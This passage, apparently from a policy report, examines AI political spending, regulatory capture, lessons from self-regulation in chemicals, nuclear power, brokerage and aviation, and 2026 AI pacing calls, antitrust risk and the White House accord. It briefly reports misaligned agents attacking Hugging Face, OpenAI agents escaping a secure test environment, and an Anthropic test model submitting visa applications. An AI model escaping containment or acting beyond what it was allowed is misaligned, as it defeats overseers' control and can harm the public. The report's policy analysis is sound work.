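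| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither network can claim a clear success from these results. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Public First backed the winner in Nebraska, but so did a cryptocurrency committee that spent about $13.5 million there, nearly 50 times as much as Public First.

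Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had also withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

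A super PAC can make its record look better by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this helped Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors have copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White counted 12 competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto or AI committees had lost nine of them. Crypto groups spent about twice as much as AI groups, so these results mostly reflect crypto spending.

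The results are weak evidence that voters want frontier safety laws. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans with AI money lost along with many who had none. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the result to anger over data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Someone who votes against a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion on how companies should test a model for dangerous capabilities.

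Election results also don't show the influence that matters most to the donors. If a legislator sees what happened to Bores and decides not to introduce an AI bill, the donors have succeeded even though no candidate lost. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi that he began donating to candidates who take AI risks seriously because politicians might feel they "can't say anything". By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates. A legislator who proposes strict rules can now expect money on both sides, which may make her less afraid but leaves her dependent on one group of AI donors for protection from another.

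### Rules that are too weak and rules that are too heavy

Some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture fear that the rules will be too weak to change what the companies do. SB 53 illustrates this concern because it lets companies write their own safety plans and limits fines to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

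Others fear that leading companies will get rules so heavy that nobody else can afford to comply. The cost of testing, reports and lawyers depends only partly on a company's size. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a rival that takes in $100 million. The leader could still gain from the rule if it drove the rival out of the market. Altman's 2023 proposal for licences prompted this suspicion because OpenAI was then the clear leader, and a licensing agency would have decided which companies could catch up.

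Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. SB 1047 would have exempted developers that did not spend $100 million training a model, unless they spent more than $10 million adapting a covered one. Thresholds do not solve the problem for every company. Companies that publish their models' weights objected that they could not control what others did with the copies, and strict duties may still begin for a growing company just as it starts to challenge the leaders.

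The companies' behaviour is evidence of which rules they expect to profit from. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which would be strange if the bill had favoured the leading developers. Most large companies have usually asked for lighter rules in California, Brussels and Congress, so weak regulation has been the more immediate danger. Anthropic is the main exception, but it stood to gain from SB 53. It already published much of what the law requires, so it had to change little, while less open competitors had to disclose more. Its lukewarm support for SB 1047 is harder to explain as self-interest, because that bill would have exposed it to lawsuits and audits that it did not then face.

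A single law can fail in both ways. It might demand hundreds of pages of documents that a small company struggles to produce, and still allow a large one to release a model that failed its safety tests. The remedy would be to require fewer documents and give somebody the power to delay the release, which people would miss if they argued only over whether the law is too strict or too lenient.

### Who benefits from the accusation?

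Companies that want no rules can also argue against them by alleging regulatory capture. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay that borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups to the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he said was hurting start-ups.

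Both men are venture capitalists. Andreessen's firm has invested in AI companies of many sizes, including Mistral, and regulation would lower the value of some of those investments. He later gave $25 million to Leading the Future to campaign for light rules. By the standard in his own essay, he has as much reason to oppose regulation as the bootleggers had to support it. His financial interest does not make him wrong about incumbents, just as Anthropic's interest in regulation does not make Amodei wrong about the danger.

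*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more careful case against a central AI regulator. It points out that groups other than AI companies might capture such an agency. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press it to block AI that threatened their income. This risk is real for an agency with broad power over how people use AI. It is smaller for one that only checks whether frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon, because the results would threaten few jobs in these professions.

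The possibility of capture is also a weak reason to have no regulator at all, because companies powerful enough to control an agency could do as they like without one. People who mainly worry that a rule will protect incumbents can ask for a higher threshold, free government testing for small companies, or a public record of every meeting between officials and lobbyists. If they would still oppose the rule after getting all of these, they have some other objection.

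## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

An industry that fears a new law can offer to police itself instead. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains when this is in the industry's interest. People harmed by an industry have to spend time and money to win a law against it, and they will do so only if the law's benefits to them would outweigh what they spend. The industry can therefore prevent the law by improving just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

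In an invented example, factory smoke will do $10 million of damage to a town. A law would prevent all of it, but the residents would have to spend $4 million to get it passed, leaving them $6 million better off. If the factories voluntarily prevent slightly more than $6 million of the damage, the residents do better by not campaigning for the law. The factories also gain, because they avoid the last and most expensive part of the clean-up. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which everyone benefits in this way. It also reports that American companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

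The bargain is worse for people who find it hard to organise. If the campaign would cost the residents $9 million, the factories need to prevent only a little over $1 million of the damage. The victims of a future AI accident can't organise at all, because nobody knows who they will be.

The residents also have to be able to see what the factories have done. American electric utilities once avoided regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from their power stations, by offering the Environmental Protection Agency a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a government inquiry, cited this case in its 2011 report as a warning to the oil industry.

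Companies can cheat one another as well as the public. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the work to the others.

### Chemicals

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies hurt the careful ones too. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe.

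Responsible Care's six codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company needed a plan for reducing its waste but chose its own target, much as AI companies choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each company also assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox tested the programme's effectiveness in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

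King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The government already required these plants to report their toxic releases, and King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Because big plants pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, then measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

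The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly. The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully have advertised large reductions. But after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test had little statistical power, because few companies joined or left after 1990. Economists later used data up to 2001, corrected for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

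The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. With a similar correction, membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%, although another method gave a reduction of less than one. Companies probably had more reason to prevent accidents because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Similarly, an AI company has a stronger incentive to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files than to stop a model from helping a terrorist.

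Critics of Responsible Care thought it needed outside inspectors, and from 2005 members had to have their management systems certified by a third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after this change and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no clear effect on accidents either. A certifier can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste without checking whether the plan is any good. An experiment with pollution auditors in India found that it also matters who chooses and pays the inspector.

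The programme still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Given what happened in the 1990s, that figure means little without the equivalent one for non-members.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear companies set up a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects every plant. Rees gave the first detailed account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that one more serious accident anywhere might turn the public against all the companies.

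The oil spill inquiry studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. By then INPO had about 400 staff and a $99 million budget to cover 66 sites run by 26 companies. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third of the team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks on site and another week or two writing its report.

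INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The industry's own insurer also charged companies less for plants with good grades. A company that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance.

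These pressures were not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found the plant's performance declining in December 1984 and gave it the lowest grade, 5, a year later. INPO's president wrote to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met its top executives, who were defensive. In late 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. The reactors kept running until 31 March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered them to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on shift.

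Engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to improve standards in the control room told the NRC about the sleeping, after first telling the managers without success. INPO's president described all this in a letter to the company's board, and Austin (1988), a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC. INPO discovered how widespread the problem was only after the shutdown. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

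INPO had much more influence once the plant was closed. It assembled a panel of industry experts, which condemned the company's plan for reopening, and it asked the company to show the criticisms to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had needed contractors who were willing to report their client and a regulator that could stop the reactors, although the industry remembers Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. The NRC had been slow too, acting nine months after it criticised the plant's management.

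INPO's system depends on secrecy. INPO argues that companies would be less open with inspectors if the public could read the reports. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NRC inspectors had to read the reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The GAO found that the NRC still did its own inspections, but in about 12 cases over two years it had decided not to issue a public warning about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. Private policing can therefore weaken public oversight even when the regulator is determined to stay independent.

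American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. The NRC must deserve some of the credit, because it tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every American nuclear company belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

### Brokerage

American stockbrokers have a private regulator with legal powers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Several AI companies want to model a standards body on this non-profit, which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and demands documents. It can fine brokers, suspend them or ban them from the industry. The law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of business.

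The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and can reduce or cancel its penalties on appeal. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not make the final decision on whether a company survived. FINRA gets most of its income, more than $1 billion a year, from fees its members pay. Its board must have more people from outside the industry than from inside it.

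The rule about the board reflects lessons from an earlier failure. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many popular shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers properly, and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. The association also separated its regulators from its market. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

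FINRA has also missed large frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a brokerage firm that belonged to FINRA. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had given its staff credible warnings between 2003 and 2005, but the staff had doubted that they had authority over certificates from a bank in Antigua. Government oversight of a private regulator helps only if the agency acts, and the SEC was slow to act too. Its own inspector general found that its Texas office had suspected a fraud since 1997.

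FINRA's everyday record is also mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of them were working in the industry again within a year. They could find this out because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO keeps its grades secret.

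FINRA's powers still make it stronger than a voluntary scheme. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks join a voluntary programme and assess much of their own risk. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed", as the National Commission recounts.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

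The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner is safe to fly, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, because the FAA cannot hire enough engineers to check everything itself and the manufacturer's engineers know the plane best. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, who reported to the agency on this work. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to run a certification unit, whose members Boeing chose and managed. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

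The FAA set the safety standards and decided how much of the checking to delegate. For the 737 MAX, it first delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was handling 79 of the 91 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to the MAX, which could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a minor feature, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

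In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a flight in Ethiopia, and that plane crashed too. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing had known about the danger. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the agency. Employees in this role had the knowledge and legal authority to protect passengers, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

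The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It told pilots what to do if the system misfired, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

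The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than the $243.6 million criminal fine it agreed to pay. Boeing's managers would surely have redesigned MCAS if they had expected the grounding. A huge penalty does little to deter people who don't believe an accident will happen. OpenAI's executives seem to have made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face.

Delegation had worked well for a long time. No large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, and employees of manufacturers had helped to certify nearly all of the planes. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The FAA also took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX again, then let Boeing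 resume part of that work in September 2025.

### Which arrangements worked

| | Who set the standard | Who inspected | What a violation cost | Could the government step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The trade association, though companies chose their own targets | The company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion in theory, but none by 2000 | Only to enforce ordinary pollution and safety laws |
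| INPO | INPO, above the legal minimum | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Embarrassment, and dearer insurance | Yes, the NRC could shut the plant |
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | FINRA staff | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the industry | Yes, the SEC could overrule FINRA or act itself |
| Boeing's certification unit | The FAA | Mostly Boeing staff | Fines, delay or grounding | Yes, the FAA could take back the work or ground the plane |

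Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, later described three features that successful schemes share in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*: an outside body can force members to comply, somebody impartial checks on them, and members can change the rules. Boeing's case suggests that outside enforcement is not enough if the regulator depends on the company to tell it when to act. The FAA had more power over Boeing than the NRC's private partner had over any nuclear plant, but Boeing's own staff did most of the checking.

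INPO's inspectors also worked in the industry, but they had good reason to be strict. An engineer from another company gained nothing by overlooking a fault at Peach Bottom, and an accident there could have closed the engineer's own plant. Most American utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. Inspectors borrowed from rival AI companies would be harder to trust, because their employers would gain customers by delaying a competitor's model, and the inspectors could learn the competitor's secrets during the inspection.

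Even good inspectors missed things that other people had noticed. General Electric's engineers reported the sleeping operators, academics spotted the odd prices on Nasdaq, and FINRA's staff had warnings about Stanford years before he was caught. A scheme for AI would need to protect people who report problems and let them report to someone who can act.

### How AI is different

AI changes much faster than any of these industries did in the periods studied. INPO's inspections took five or six weeks and took place every two years, which suited reactors that ran for decades. A leading AI company may release several models between inspections. Inspectors could keep up better if they checked how a company tests and monitors all its models, rather than each model separately, but Responsible Care suggests that good procedures on paper may not reduce harm.

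AI also has no settled safety standard for an inspector to apply. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers agree on how to estimate this. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the chance that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic. An AI scheme would have to begin with vaguer rules, which would give companies more room to interpret them in their own favour. FINRA and INPO both revise their rules as they learn, so the lack of a settled standard is a reason to start with a body that can change its rules quickly.

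Because there are few frontier AI companies, they could watch one another closely, and each knows that a disaster at one would hurt the rest. But expelling one of four leading AI labs from a self-regulatory body would disrupt millions of customers and perhaps the government, so the lab might doubt that anybody would do it. FINRA, by contrast, can expel one brokerage firm out of thousands without most investors noticing. A body with only four main members would also depend on each for a large part of its income.

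Industries have usually tightened safety only after a serious accident. INPO followed Three Mile Island, Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after its second crash. This is a terrible way to learn, but it works when the industry can survive the accident and fix the cause. It would not work if people lost control of an AI system, so AI companies would have to learn from near misses. INPO does this for nuclear power by collecting reports of unusual events from every plant, working out which could happen elsewhere, and warning the other operators. OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents could serve the same purpose if every company had to contribute and an independent body decided which incidents mattered.

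Finally, foreign competitors can escape an American scheme. Peach Bottom's customers could not switch to a Chinese reactor when the NRC closed the plant, but if an American AI scheme held back a model for a year, some customers could switch to a Chinese model, and anyone could download one with similar abilities within months. Aviation partly solved this problem because a plane needs permission to land in each country it serves, so China could ground the MAX before the FAA did. A country can also require AI companies to get permission before selling services to its citizens, but it cannot easily stop people from running a downloaded model on their own computers.

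## Can companies bind themselves and one another?

A company that won't delay a model alone might delay it if its rivals delayed theirs too. In the two-firm example above, both firms would gain if both waited, but each would still profit from breaking a promise to wait. A joint promise is reliable only if the companies can see whether the others are keeping it, and if breaking it would leave a company worse off than keeping it.

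### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown Amodei what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

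Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI might deceive people or escape control. He now thinks that even a year or two of extra time for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
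- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides are complying.

The first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could do alone and immediately committed to. The evaluators would make a joint slowdown easier to check, because rivals can see what Anthropic releases but not what it is training. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But Anthropic invited its evaluators and could end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

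Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

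A limit on ability would be worse for the leader. If no company could train a model above a certain level until it had better safeguards, the leader would reach that level first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Whether pacing would serve Anthropic's interests therefore depends on which kind of limit the companies choose.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf, and a court will usually find the agreement illegal whatever reason the bakers give. AI companies that agree to delay better models are similarly agreeing to offer customers less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that courts may treat a joint pause in development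 as such a restriction on output.

Companies have been accused of slowing one another down for bad reasons before. In 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a research agreement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Good intentions are not a complete defence either. American engineers once had an ethics code that stopped them from competing on price, and they argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, saying that anyone who thought competition was bad for an industry should take the matter to Congress.

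Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports.

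The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed to do something, since four executives can publicly endorse the same idea without making a deal. Four days after the subscribers sued, Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models between them, which counts against a pact to slow down.

The legal risk depends on how firmly companies commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. In the loosest version, nobody promises anything and companies pause only because of public pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* concludes that a company that pauses this way, without even an implied agreement, probably breaks no law. In a stricter version, the companies sign contracts to commission outside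 tests and to pause if a model fails. A contract would be more reliable for rivals than public pressure, but it would also give a court clear evidence of an agreement.

Amodei wrote that the labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and he asked the government to mediate talks between them "or at least enable" them. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but their customers could still sue. Congress could protect the companies more fully by passing an antitrust exemption.

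Congress would have reason to be careful about allowing a joint slowdown, because it could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Each company could spend less on training and sell its existing models for longer. Sharing incident reports and testing methods carries less legal risk, since companies can do both and still compete to build the best model.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic's embedded evaluators had begun work by November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped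 to formalise them. He still considered stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again the weekend before, and the company paused training for a second time. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but was selling a newer model by November. Google worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on a standards body, and Musk signed an accord at the White House.

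The companies kept releasing new models, however. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its review *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A rival looking for signs of restraint would have seen very few. But the releases don't prove that the companies ignored their own calls. They had probably trained some of these models before September, and Amodei had asked for more time on safeguards, not for an end to new models.

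Amodei thinks companies can also influence one another without any agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic because of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. Three rivals followed Anthropic in promising to pause, but all four companies later weakened that promise. Competition for staff may be enough to spread a practice that costs little money, but a company that delays its best model may lose more in customers than it gains in recruits.

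### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four parts:

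- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they find.
- **An external auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
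- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the four parts limits the pace of development or requires a company to delay a release. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

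The arrangement resembles a bank's layers of checks, in which staff control their own risks, internal and external auditors test the controls, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, and the accord has no equivalent rules. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they have some, each auditor will have to judge a company largely by the company's own idea of adequate control.

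The accord also has no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue a company that deceives consumers, including by breaking a public promise. But the commission would struggle to prove that a company had broken promises as general as these. The signatories also left open whether their promises would later become law.

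On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines with the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan lists what each company has to do:

| What the company does | By when |
|---|---|
| Sets up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engages an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publishes a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
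| Adopts minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Tries to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

Each company must therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards that the auditor will check are due. None of the five deadlines is for finishing the audit, so a company could meet them all without a completed audit. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

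The accord could still change a lot at the companies that have done the least. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in the summer, and the company would not answer their survey. A capable auditor with access to xAI's models would learn far more than those reviewers could. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it may have to change very little.

The task force may also put pressure on companies in ways that the accord doesn't mention. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system for labs to report hacks and other incidents early, and it warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first case, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), concerned an Anthropic test model that had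 submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

Companies have reason to take such warnings seriously, since the White House has already restricted who may use their models and ordered agencies to drop a supplier. But it used those powers at its own discretion, so an auditor's bad report will not automatically have consequences for a company, and a president who wants the industry to move quickly may overlook it.

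### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a body that could develop the common standards the accord lacks. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hassabis's July proposal, modelled on FINRA, started the discussions. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing it before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September.

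The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against the idea, and Nvidia opposed it too. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if its customers trained models more slowly, and Meta, which trails the leading labs, might not want those labs to write its rules. Both companies did sign the White House accord, which lets them choose their own auditors.

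On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with a joint safety body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December they had not announced a launch.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Certification would fix one weakness of the accord, which lets a company hire any friendly firm as its auditor. The companies have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

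Without the government, the authority would resemble FINRA much less than Hassabis intended. Brokers have to join FINRA by law, but an AI company could stay out of the authority or leave when a standard became expensive. A federal agency also oversees FINRA, and that oversight protects much of what FINRA does from antitrust lawsuits. A private authority that made a member delay a model would lack that protection, and its three founders would be among the most likely to be sued.

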